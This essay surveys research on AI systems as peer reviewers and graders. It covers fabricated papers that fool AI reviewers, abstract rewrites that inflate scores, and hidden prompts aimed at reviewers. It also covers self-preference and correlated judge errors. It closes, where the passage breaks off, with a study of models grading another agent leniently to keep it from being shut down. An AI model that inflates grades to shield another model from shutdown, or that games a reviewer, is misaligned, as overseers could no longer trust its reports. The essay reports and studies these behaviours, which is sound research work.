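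Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly.

Biswas and colleagues also measured how many faults the system could find. They had a language model plant one flaw in each of 783 copies of papers from the previous year's conference, and a judge model decided whether the system's review identified it. For comparison, they ran the same papers through a simpler system that asked for a review in a single prompt.

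| Type of planted flaw | Found with a single prompt | Found by the AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system was much better than the single prompt, but it still missed more than a third of the flaws. It did worst on flaws of significance, which fits the complaint about novelty and importance. The stage that looked specifically for these flaws found 53% of them, but the final review left some of those out. The test also scored reviews only on the planted flaws they found, so a long list of trivial or mistaken objections would not lower a review's score, although authors and reviewers would have to read them all.

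### Comparisons with human reviewers

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on other researchers' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 review each of 124 papers twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no outside tools, and once with specially prepared instructions and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared these reviews with the 134 human ones, and former editors of major journals judged a sample of the pairs. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews won on every criterion by wide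 margins, contained no invented sources, and had about a third of the human rate of incorrect claims.

A model judge may prefer a text because another model wrote it. To test for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the papers, because a fluent but generic review can score well. These checks and the editors' verdicts make it harder to explain the result by style alone.

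But the result concerns advice more than decisions to accept or reject papers. rapidPeer's reviewers are instructed to help authors revise, and not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. A reviewer could give excellent advice and still be bad at choosing which papers to accept. King and Worthington also did not measure whether papers improved more after AI advice than after human advice.

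Two smaller comparisons of reviews for medical journals reached different results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers made more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

The second comparison, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half of which the journal had accepted. It compared 41 reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with 77 human reviews from the journal's records. Two investigators put all the reviews into the same format and removed typical signs of AI writing. Two editors then scored them without knowing who or what had written each one.

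The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14, and the human reviews averaged 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues say the AI reviews did better on five of their seven criteria, including precision and balance. By their own statistical test, the AI reviews also did better on a sixth, understanding of the manuscript. The remaining criterion, politeness, showed no clear difference.

These higher scores did not make the AI's recommendations more accurate. The recommendations matched the journal's final decision for 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%), compared with 23 of 32 (71.9%) for the human reviewers' majority recommendation, excluding ties. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

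Both figures are imperfect measures of judgement. The journal's editors had the human reviews when they decided, which should raise the human figure. The AI models used a "deep research" mode, which typically searches the web, and all 40 articles have since appeared in print. A search could have returned the published version, which would show which journal had accepted the paper.

*Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compares first decisions by people and AI models on 300 ophthalmology manuscripts. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. The cardiology models, by contrast, recommended rejection in 41% of their reviews, so the choice of model and instructions can matter a great deal. A reviewer that approves almost every manuscript is no use for deciding which to publish, even if its comments are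 helpful.

### Does the same paper get the same score?

A reviewer's score should also stay the same if nothing about the paper changes. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which several models each reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. The steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point across all ten reviews for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

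Ten matching scores in a row is a strict test, though Voss treats the 56.5% match rate as a basic failure. If a model gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time, all ten scores would match for only about 57% of papers. A one-point change can still matter near the line between acceptance and rejection, where many papers fall.

Human reviewers disagree a lot as well. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) analyses the scores of 8,655 ICLR 2025 submissions. Only about 33% of the variation in individual scores came from differences between papers, and the rest came from differences between reviewers of the same paper. If this share is $r$, the corresponding share for an average of $k$ reviewers is

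$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.327$ and the conference's average of 4.05 reviewers per paper, the result is 0.663, so averaging four reviewers' scores about doubles the reliability of the score.

These figures are not directly comparable with the Auckland results, because rerunning a model is more like asking the same reviewer again than asking a second one. The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent errors. Ten reviews from one model all share its preferences, so averaging them helps less than the formula suggests.

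*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) shows that an AI reviewer can be consistent but much more lenient than a conference. Six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. One of them, Jev, changed its rating on a second review in only 5% of cases. But when the papers came with a statement that no AI had been used, Jev rated 99% of them "weak accept" or higher, and two other reviewers did the same for 96% and 99%. By comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions.

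A conference could correct for an AI reviewer's generosity by accepting the top quarter of papers, whatever their scores, but the reviewer would still need to rank the papers correctly. In *PaperScorer* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted ICLR's decisions with 65.1% accuracy, and a model trained for the task reached 68.9%.

The conference's decisions are an imperfect standard. For 678 papers from ICLR 2025, the correlation between human review scores and later citations was about 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the trained model's predictions, it was about 0.25. Citations are also a rough measure of quality, since they depend partly on how fashionable a subject is. Peer review has nothing like the rules of Go, which settle who won, so researchers have to compare AI reviewers with several imperfect standards.

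### Invented results and reworded abstracts

In all these comparisons, the authors presumably wrote for human readers, but authors now have a reason to write for AI reviewers too. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 in full and edited many others. Such detectors make mistakes, but even a much lower figure would mean that many authors receive AI reviews.

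In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers about research that never took place. GPT-5 wrote papers with invented data, graphs and results, using several kinds of deceptive presentation. Three older OpenAI models then reviewed them. The researchers set the passing score at 7 because that brought the acceptance rate for real ICLR 2025 papers closest to the conference's own rate of about 32%.

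With the most successful kind of deception, 67% of the invented papers passed, about twice the rate for real papers. The often-quoted figure of 82% is based on a slightly lower passing score. The least successful kind of deception got 32% of papers through at the higher passing score.

Depending on the kind of deception, at least one of the three reviewer models raised a concern about research integrity in 31% to 52% of the papers. But a concern often had no effect on the score. The model o3, which raised by far the most concerns, still gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged.

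Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for fabrication in 50 real and 50 invented papers. The share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, yet the share that passed also rose, from 28% to 44%. The best detector classified 67% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, but it wrongly flagged 45% of the real papers. Jiang and colleagues suggest accepting a paper with an integrity warning only if a senior reviewer overrides the warning.

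The experiment did not include human reviewers, who might have missed many of the same fabrications. A reviewer without access to a paper's data or code cannot confirm that its experiments took place. Newer models may detect more inconsistencies, but invented numbers that are consistent with one another would still look real.

Rewording a paper with real results can also raise its score. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by people and half by AI. The abstract made up about 3.5% of each paper's text. An AI reviewer scored each version eight times, and the researchers counted a rewrite as successful if the average score rose by a statistically significant amount.

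They tried three styles of rewriting, and at least one succeeded for about 38% of the papers. With three tries per paper, chance alone should produce a success for at most about 15%, so most of the effect appears to be real. Counting only the successes, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

All three styles worked, although only one exaggerated the paper's contribution and the other two were meant to stay faithful to its content. Even though the experiments were the same, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, which a clearer abstract might fairly improve. The effect often carried over to other reviewer models, but with a lower success rate. Rewriting took about five minutes and $1 per paper.

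The results were weaker for 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*. The rewriting succeeded for four of them with Gemini 3 Flash and for one with GPT-5.4 Mini, which is the number the statistical test would produce by chance. These papers were about twice as long, which may have made the abstract less important.

Other researchers have found similar effects. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) reports that changes to presentation alone raised AI scores in a study of over 500 preprints. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), language models rewrote 60 papers from ICLR 2026 without feedback from the reviewers. All three reviewer models raised more scores than they lowered. Most of the larger edits added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

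### Why a helpful reviewer can be easy to fool

An AI reviewer can give good advice on most papers and still be easy to manipulate, because these results come from different kinds of papers. Careful work and careful writing tend to go together in ordinary papers, so a reviewer that relies partly on the writing will often be right.

Suppose that 50 of 100 papers are sound. Of these, 40 have a confident, well-organised abstract, compared with 10 of the 50 unsound papers. A reviewer that looked only for such an abstract would judge 80 of the 100 papers correctly. If the other 40 unsound papers then got confident, well-organised abstracts too, the same reviewer would accept every unsound paper, and its accuracy would fall to 40%. Real AI reviewers read much more than the abstract, but experiments by Li and colleagues show that the abstract's wording can still affect how they judge the science.

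KataGo's losses to a trained adversary showed that a system can perform well on average and still fail in cases that someone deliberately looks for. When authors use an AI reviewer's scores to improve their papers' chances of acceptance, the papers it receives become less like the ones researchers tested it on.

Errors in comments also do less harm than errors in scores. An author can check each comment against the paper and ignore the bad ones, so a review with three useful points and two mistaken ones may still help. A score combines the reviewer's judgements into one number, and an editor cannot easily remove the mistaken part. In BadScientist, a reader of the full review could have acted on a warning about fabrication, but a program that used only the score would have accepted the paper.

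Li and colleagues found that successful rewriting often made the scores more consistent as well as higher. An editor who reran the review to check a score could therefore become more confident in an inflated one.

### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, brought AI authors and AI reviewers together. An AI system had to be the first author of each paper and do a substantial part of the work, though people could be co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe how the organisers chose the papers:

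1. The conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete.
2. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6.
3. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews.
4. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

The organisers had adjusted the reviewers' instructions so that their scores would follow human scores on past ICLR papers, but the three models still had very different standards. The last column shows the average gap between each model's scores and the human experts' on the 79 papers that both reviewed.

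| Reviewer | Average score for all papers | Average gap from human scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The largest possible gap on this scale is 5 points, so Gemini's scores were a poor substitute for human scores. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful", but the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results.

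Gemini's higher scores also affected which papers the human experts saw. A paper with a 3 from GPT-5, a 3 from Claude and a 6 from Gemini would average 4 and go to the experts, even though two of the three models had scored it below the threshold. Ranking each model's scores separately before combining them would have reduced this effect.

The AI reviewers did find real mistakes. All three noticed that one paper's abstract contradicted its results, and one reviewer caught a number in the text that didn't match a table. These errors can be found by reading the paper alone, but references have to be checked elsewhere, and for that the organisers used a separate program that searched the web. The program flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the submissions. Another program found two papers with hidden attempts to influence the AI reviewers, and the organisers rejected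 both.

The organisers turned down 31 of the 79 papers that had passed the AI stage. This share is not an error rate for the AI reviewers, because their scores also counted in the final decision and some of the rejected papers may have been good ones that narrowly missed a place. Human experts did not review the 174 papers that the AI reviewers had scored too low to pass, so it is unknown how many of those were good.

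## AI authors and AI reviewers that improve together

The AI reviewers at Agents4Science reviewed the AI authors' papers once, and neither group learned from the other. A developer can instead use an AI reviewer's verdicts to improve AI authors, and then try to improve the reviewer as well. In two well-known research systems, AI judges already grade AI work, but the judges stay largely the same while the work improves.

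### Two systems that came before

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research from start to finish. It proposes ideas, discards those that closely resemble published work, runs experiments and writes a paper. An automated reviewer then writes five reviews of the paper and, acting as area chair, combines them into a decision.

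On human-written papers from 2025, the reviewer's balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021. It was 69% on older papers, some of which the model may have seen in training. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped build the system, says the reviewer "matches human performance". But the reviewer accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. For the human reviewers, the figures were reversed, at 17% and 52%.

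Wrong acceptances matter more when most papers are weak. If 10 of 100 AI-written papers deserved to be accepted, then at these error rates the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of them and 47 of the other 90, while human reviewers would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones. After people had picked out the most promising work at each stage, Lu and colleagues sent three of the system's papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and one scored high enough to get in. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, suggests in UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) that the system could grow into communities of AI agents that build on their own discoveries. In such a community, each wrongly accepted paper could mislead later work.

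*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that proposes research hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. A ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time, and for the top-rated ones it simulates a debate between scientists before picking a winner. Other agents combine or refine the leading hypotheses, and the new versions also compete. A further agent summarises recurring faults and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions, but no model's weights change at any point.

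Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the rating tracks quality by having the system answer difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. The evidence is weaker for research hypotheses, which have no answer key. Experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 research goals without knowing which system had produced them. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a random order would give 2.5. In laboratory tests on leukaemia cells, three of five drugs that experts had chosen from the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions reduced the cells' survival. The laboratory tested no low-ranked suggestions for comparison, so this result doesn't show that the rating helped to identify effective drugs.

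### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine searches

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge change too. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) tests its changes instead. "Red Queen" refers to the hypothesis in biology that a species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

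The system keeps the language model fixed (GPT-5.5 in most of the experiments) and changes the code around it, such as the instructions, the tools and the order of the steps. Each version of this code contains an agent that does the work (such as a paper writer), an agent that grades that work (such as a reviewer), and a meta-agent that edits the code. The meta-agent can edit everything in its version, including its own instructions, but it cannot change the program that keeps the scores.

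The search starts from one version with very simple instructions. It then repeatedly does one of two things. It either has a meta-agent edit a copy of an existing version, or tests a version on a single task and records a success or a failure. To decide which version to copy, it looks at the success rate of that version and all its descendants together:

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \frac{S^C_a}{S^C_a + F^C_a}$$

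Here $S^C_a$ and $F^C_a$ are the total successes and failures of version $a$ and all its descendants. A version that passed 4 of 10 tests, but whose descendants passed 26 of 30, has a rate of 75%. The search uses this rate because a version's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. The choice is partly random, so versions with few results can still be picked.

The system picks a winner using a cautious estimate of each version's success rate, which Iacob and colleagues call its best-belief. For a version with $S$ successes and $F$ failures, this estimate is the 5th percentile of the Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+F$, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is. A version that has passed all five of its tests gets 0.61, while one that has passed all 20 gets 0.87.

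### Why the reviewer changes only at checkpoints

The system divides the search into epochs. For paper writing, an epoch works like this:

1. The system freezes one reviewer, which grades the papers of every writer.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops other reviewers and tests them on papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
3. At a checkpoint, the reviewer with the highest best-belief on those papers takes over. In a tie, the current one stays.
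4. If the reviewer changes, the system erases every result that depended on the old one. It keeps the papers, and the new reviewer grades them again if the search returns to their writers.

Freezing the reviewer within an epoch makes the writers' results comparable. If a lenient reviewer accepts 30 of one writer's 40 papers and a strict reviewer accepts 20 of another's, the counts don't show which writer is better. Freezing the reviewer also gives each writer a fixed chance of success on each task during the epoch, so the mathematical analysis of the original search method, which assumed an unchanging standard, still applies.

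But a reviewer that never changes eventually stops being useful. Iacob and colleagues ran the search with a fixed reviewer and a different model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers, although people had accepted only half of the papers in the human collection. Its verdicts could no longer distinguish a good writer from a better one. J-Zero's developers argue that a frozen judge fails in a similar way.

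The human decisions prevent a reviewer from winning the job by being generous to the writers. J-Zero's judge learned from assumptions about which answer was better, whereas here a challenger has to agree with people more often than the current reviewer does. Let $Q(e)$ be reviewer $e$'s true accuracy on the labelled papers. If the system's estimate for every candidate is within $\eta$ of the truth, then

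$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge \max_e Q(e) - 2\eta \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

If accuracy estimates can be off by up to 3 points, a reviewer that is really 80% accurate and one that is really 86% accurate might both score 83%. The system could then pick a reviewer that is up to 6 points worse than the other. If it tests every candidate on all the labelled papers, accuracy on those papers rises with each replacement. This guarantee covers only those papers, which people wrote, so a reviewer can keep passing the test while misjudging AI-written papers.

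Erasing old results stops a past reviewer's preferences from influencing the search. When Iacob and colleagues left out this step, outdated results piled up, the reviewer stopped changing and the search kept returning to the same versions. But the final reviewer was hardly less accurate. It agreed with the human decisions 92.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% in the full system, and both figures have margins of error of about 10 points. The experiment supports erasing old results to keep the search from stalling, but doesn't yet show that this produces better reviewers.

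Regrading takes computation, so the checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Even if the reviewer changed at every checkpoint, the total number of regradings would be at most twice the number of evaluations in the search. With evenly spaced checkpoints, it would grow with the square of the number of evaluations.

### Coding, where tests already give a grade

Iacob and colleagues compared the RQGM with a baseline that uses the same search method but keeps its evaluators fixed. For coding, they used DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with tests that determine whether a solution works. The baseline relied on the tests alone, while the RQGM added verdicts from a code reviewer that it was developing at the same time. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, which limits how much the model reasons before it answers. The table shows the share of 28 unseen tasks that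 each coder solved.

| Coder | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQGM | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a standard set of tools | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |

The main result is a lead of two tasks out of 28, with 23 solved (82.1%) compared with 21 (75.0%). The RQGM also used more computation to find its best coder, about 587 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) compared with the baseline's 429 million. More searching alone would probably not have closed the gap, because the baseline continued to about 2.5 billion tokens without finding a better coder.

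The code reviewer's verdicts are unlikely to explain the lead. Seven different reviewers followed the initial one, and all but the last accepted at least 81% of the solutions that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues say these reviewers gave the search "almost no signal". The last one accepted only 21% of failing solutions, but it also accepted only 35% of working ones, and it was not yet in use when the search found its winning coder. The reviewer had been replaced three times by then. Each replacement scored higher on labelled solutions than the one before, but the scores started so low that the reviewer was still of little use.

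Work on the reviewer may have helped indirectly. Of the accepted versions that changed any code, 83% changed parts that the coder and reviewer share, or changed both agents. A better tool for reading a software project, for example, could help with both jobs. The lead could also be luck. On Polyglot, an older set of programming exercises, the RQGM solved 71.7% of 166 unseen tasks and the baseline solved 69.9%, a difference of three tasks, although the RQGM used fewer tokens.

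Another experiment changed the tasks during the search but kept the judge the same. Agents wrote reward functions, the rules for scoring behaviour in reinforcement learning, for a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk. Partway through, the RQGM put a growing obstacle in the robot's path. Iacob and colleagues then had the best agent from each search write rewards for jumping, which no agent had practised. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without it. This is a small sample, but a physics simulator measured the jumps, so the result did not depend on a model's scoring.

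### Papers that only AI reviewers have read

No test can settle whether a new paper is good, so the writers here depend entirely on the reviewer. Each writer receives the title and abstract of a real paper and writes the rest. The AI Scientist also runs experiments, but Iacob and colleagues describe no such stage for their writers.

Each finished writer produced 100 papers, which went to a panel of four AI reviewers. The table shows how many papers each reviewer accepted. The RQGM's first writer comes from a search that cost about as much as the baseline's, and its second from one that cost about five times as much.

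| Reviewer | Baseline writer | RQGM writer, similar cost | RQGM writer, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Reviewer from HyperAgents, an earlier self-improving system | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Baseline's reviewer | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| RQGM's reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

One reviewer on the panel came from the RQGM and might favour papers by writers that developed alongside it. Leaving it out changes little, since the other three reviewers average about 26 for the baseline's writer and 42 for the RQGM's writer at similar cost. But all four reviewers run on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers, and they may well share the model's preferences although their code and instructions differ. The number of papers they accept from the same writer also ranges from 5 to 86, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel.

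The baseline may also have been easy to beat. Its writers were judged by the AI Scientist's reviewer, which accepted only one of the final writer's 100 papers. A reviewer that rejects or accepts nearly everything gives a search little information about which writers are better. Part of the RQGM's lead may therefore come from replacing an unsuitable reviewer, and a fixed but less strict one might have achieved some of the same gain.

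No person reviewed the papers. The results show that the RQGM's writers are better at getting papers accepted by this panel, which could mean that their papers are better or that they are more persuasive. *BadScientist* found that AI reviewers often accept papers about research that never took place, and a writer that has only an abstract to work from may have to invent the results.

### Making the reviewer stricter with AI papers

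The baseline's search had also produced a reviewer by selecting for agreement with human decisions. On 100 unseen papers by people, it agreed with those decisions 88% of the time, more than any other reviewer in the study. It accepted 45% of these papers but between 64% and 86% of the AI-written ones. Iacob and colleagues treat this as self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to favour work like its own. The test on human papers could not have revealed this bias because it included no AI-written papers.

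Their remedy uses the replaced reviewer's mistakes. When a new reviewer takes over, the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted become a test for later challengers, which score better if they reject them. A challenger's score is then

$$Q_P = \tfrac{1}{2}p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}r_P$$

where $p_+$ is the share of good human papers it accepts, $p_-$ the share of bad human papers it rejects, and $r_P$ the share of the old reviewer's accepted AI papers that it rejects. Suppose one reviewer accepts 80% of the good human papers, rejects 90% of the bad ones and rejects 20% of the AI papers. It scores 0.675. A stricter reviewer with 65%, 95% and 70% scores about 0.74 and wins, although its accuracy on human papers is 80% and its rival's is 85%.

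The search selected a reviewer whose instructions require a clear contribution, sound methods and evidence for every claim, and include the line "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone". The meta-agent had written them early in the search, but the system chose them only after the score included credit for rejecting AI papers.

The new reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of those by the RQGM's two writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the RQGM's best all-round version before the change. The test had 50 good human papers, which had been accepted, and 50 bad ones, which had been rejected, so the reviewer's acceptances in each group can be calculated. They fell from 38 to 31 for the good papers and from 4 to 1 for the bad ones, which means that 7 of the 10 additional rejections were good papers.

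Iacob and colleagues describe the new reviewer as equally strict with human and AI work, but the formula rewards a reviewer for rejecting as many of the collected AI papers as possible, not for treating the two equally. The similar acceptance rates also depend on which writer produced the AI papers, since the same reviewer accepted only 10% of those by the baseline's writer. Equal rates are fair only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones on average. If the AI papers report experiments that nobody ran, the right acceptance rate could be close to zero, and a reviewer that accepts 30% would be far too lenient. Settling this would require people to read the AI papers and decide which deserve to be accepted.

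### Proofs and the system's own grader

For mathematical proofs, the RQGM developed a prover and a grader together. Candidate graders had to match the marks out of 7 that people had given to proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Three AI graders then marked each finished prover's work on 20 unseen problems. One of the provers used for comparison, IMO25, was designed by hand for such problems.

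| Prover | Average mark, three graders | Average mark without the RQGM's grader |
|---|---|---|
| RQGM, longer search | 4.33 | 4.03 |
| IMO25 | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Baseline | 3.73 | 3.60 |

The RQGM prover leads IMO25 only when the RQGM's own grader is included. Without that grader, IMO25 is ahead by 0.05 marks, which is effectively a tie because each three-grader average has a standard error of about 0.4. Matching a specialised system is still an achievement for a prover that started from simple instructions, and it beats the baseline with or without its own grader. It needed a longer search to do so, since an RQGM prover from an earlier stage scored 3.73, the same as the baseline.

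The number of proofs with full marks is more informative. All three graders gave full marks to 11 of IMO25's 20 proofs and 9 of the baseline's. They disagreed only about the RQGM's best prover, whose own grader gave full marks to 12 proofs while the others gave them to 8 and 9. One would expect this if the prover had learned to write proofs that suit its grader.

The grader may instead have recognised good proofs that the other two marked down. During the search, the meta-agent had changed its instructions to give credit for correct proofs that are brief or differ from the model solution, because human markers do. This grader matched human marks better than the other two on a separate set of proofs, but no human expert has graded the proofs in this comparison.

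## Models that grade other models too kindly

Iacob and colleagues blamed self-preference bias when one of their reviewers accepted far more AI-written papers than human-written ones, but nobody had checked whether the AI-written papers were worse. A judge without this bias can still overrate another model's work if both models make the same mistakes. It may also grade another model generously if it has information that a low grade would get that model shut down.

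### Do models favour their own writing?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) linked models' bias toward their own text to their ability to recognise it. Without special training, all three language models tested on summaries could tell their own text from other sources more than half the time, which is better than guessing. The researchers then trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, and found that a model's preference for its own text rose roughly linearly with this ability.

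Changing one model's recognition gives better evidence of a cause than comparing several existing models, because existing models differ in many ways. The researchers also trained models on other properties that might have produced the same pattern.

A model may also prefer its own work because that work is better. Suppose a model writes the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs. A perfect judge would choose its answers 70 times, but a test that expects an even split would count this as a 20-point bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for mixing bias with real differences in quality.

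*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) points out a related fault in studies that draw the judges and the writers from the same group of models. Each judge compares its own outputs with those of all the other models, so no two judges have the same set of competitors. The strongest model has only weaker competitors, so it will look the most biased even if every model judges perfectly.

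Some later studies used verdicts from other judges to control for quality. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, even these did not separate legitimate self-preference from the harmful kind, in which a judge picks its own answer over a better one. Suppose a judge makes this mistake in 40 of 100 pairs where the rival's answer is better. Some of those mistakes may happen because the questions are hard. If the same judge picks the worse answer in 35 of 100 equally hard pairs written by other models, only about 5 of its 40 mistakes come from favouring itself, and hiding the author's name could prevent at most those 5.

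### When different models make the same mistake

A judge's errors do the most harm when the solver makes the same ones. Suppose a solver and a judge each get 80% of a set of questions right, and the judge accepts an answer if it matches its own. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers never match, the judge accepts 64% of the solver's answers, all of them correct. If they miss the same questions and give the same wrong answers, the judge gives the solver a score of 100%, although a fifth of its answers are wrong.

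*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. Overall agreement would be a poor measure, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions. The study found that models' errors coincide, and more so when the models share a developer or a basic design, or are individually more accurate. Better judges may therefore be less independent of one another, although two good models may also choose the same wrong option because it is the closest to the truth.

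Agreement among models can also reveal a flawed test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each had nine wrong options, so if the models had picked among those at random, about 23% of them should have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. But some of this agreement came from flaws in the test, so counting every case as a shared mistake would overstate the problem.

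Shared errors matter most when a developer combines several judges. Suppose three judges each decide correctly whether to accept a paper 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The first term covers the cases where all three judges are right, and the second covers those where exactly two are. If the judges always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. The middle row of the table assumes that the judges give one shared verdict on half the papers and judge independently on the rest.

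| Errors | Majority is right | All three agree | Verdict is right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| Shared on half the papers | 84.8% | 76% | 86.3% |
| Always shared | 80% | 100% | 80% |

As the judges' errors become more alike, the judges agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A developer who sees only the verdicts could easily mistake the panel in the bottom row for an excellent one. Adding judges helps little. In the middle row, even a panel of unlimited size would be right only 90% of the time.

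*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. By comparison, the majority vote of 15 judges who were each right only 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions would be right about 95% of the time if their errors were independent.

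The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to the panel, since a developer needs an answer key to know which model is best. The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer but cannot find it by voting. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a test with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

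### When a low mark means shutdown

In these tests, nothing happened to a model that got a low mark. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Potter, Song and colleagues tested what eight models do when a low mark has consequences. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

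The details of the set-up appear in the supplement to a later paper by the group, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*. An agent works for a fictional company called OpenBrain and has to mark another agent. There are two versions of the task:

- The agent scores 20 of the other agent's outputs, such as answers to mathematics and science questions. A company document states that any agent with an average below a threshold, 80% for the factual questions, will be shut down. The outputs deserve a lower average than that.
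- The agent reads a year of the other agent's revenue and costs and gives it a grade from A to C. The figures deserve a C, and a C means shutdown.

The agent has a memory file describing 47 rounds of games in which it and the other agent could cooperate or cheat. The file lists a trust score for the other agent of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, depending on the run. Nobody asks the agent to protect the other agent.

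A careless or lenient judge might give a passing mark whatever the consequences. The researchers therefore also ran the tasks without any mention of shutdown and subtracted that result:

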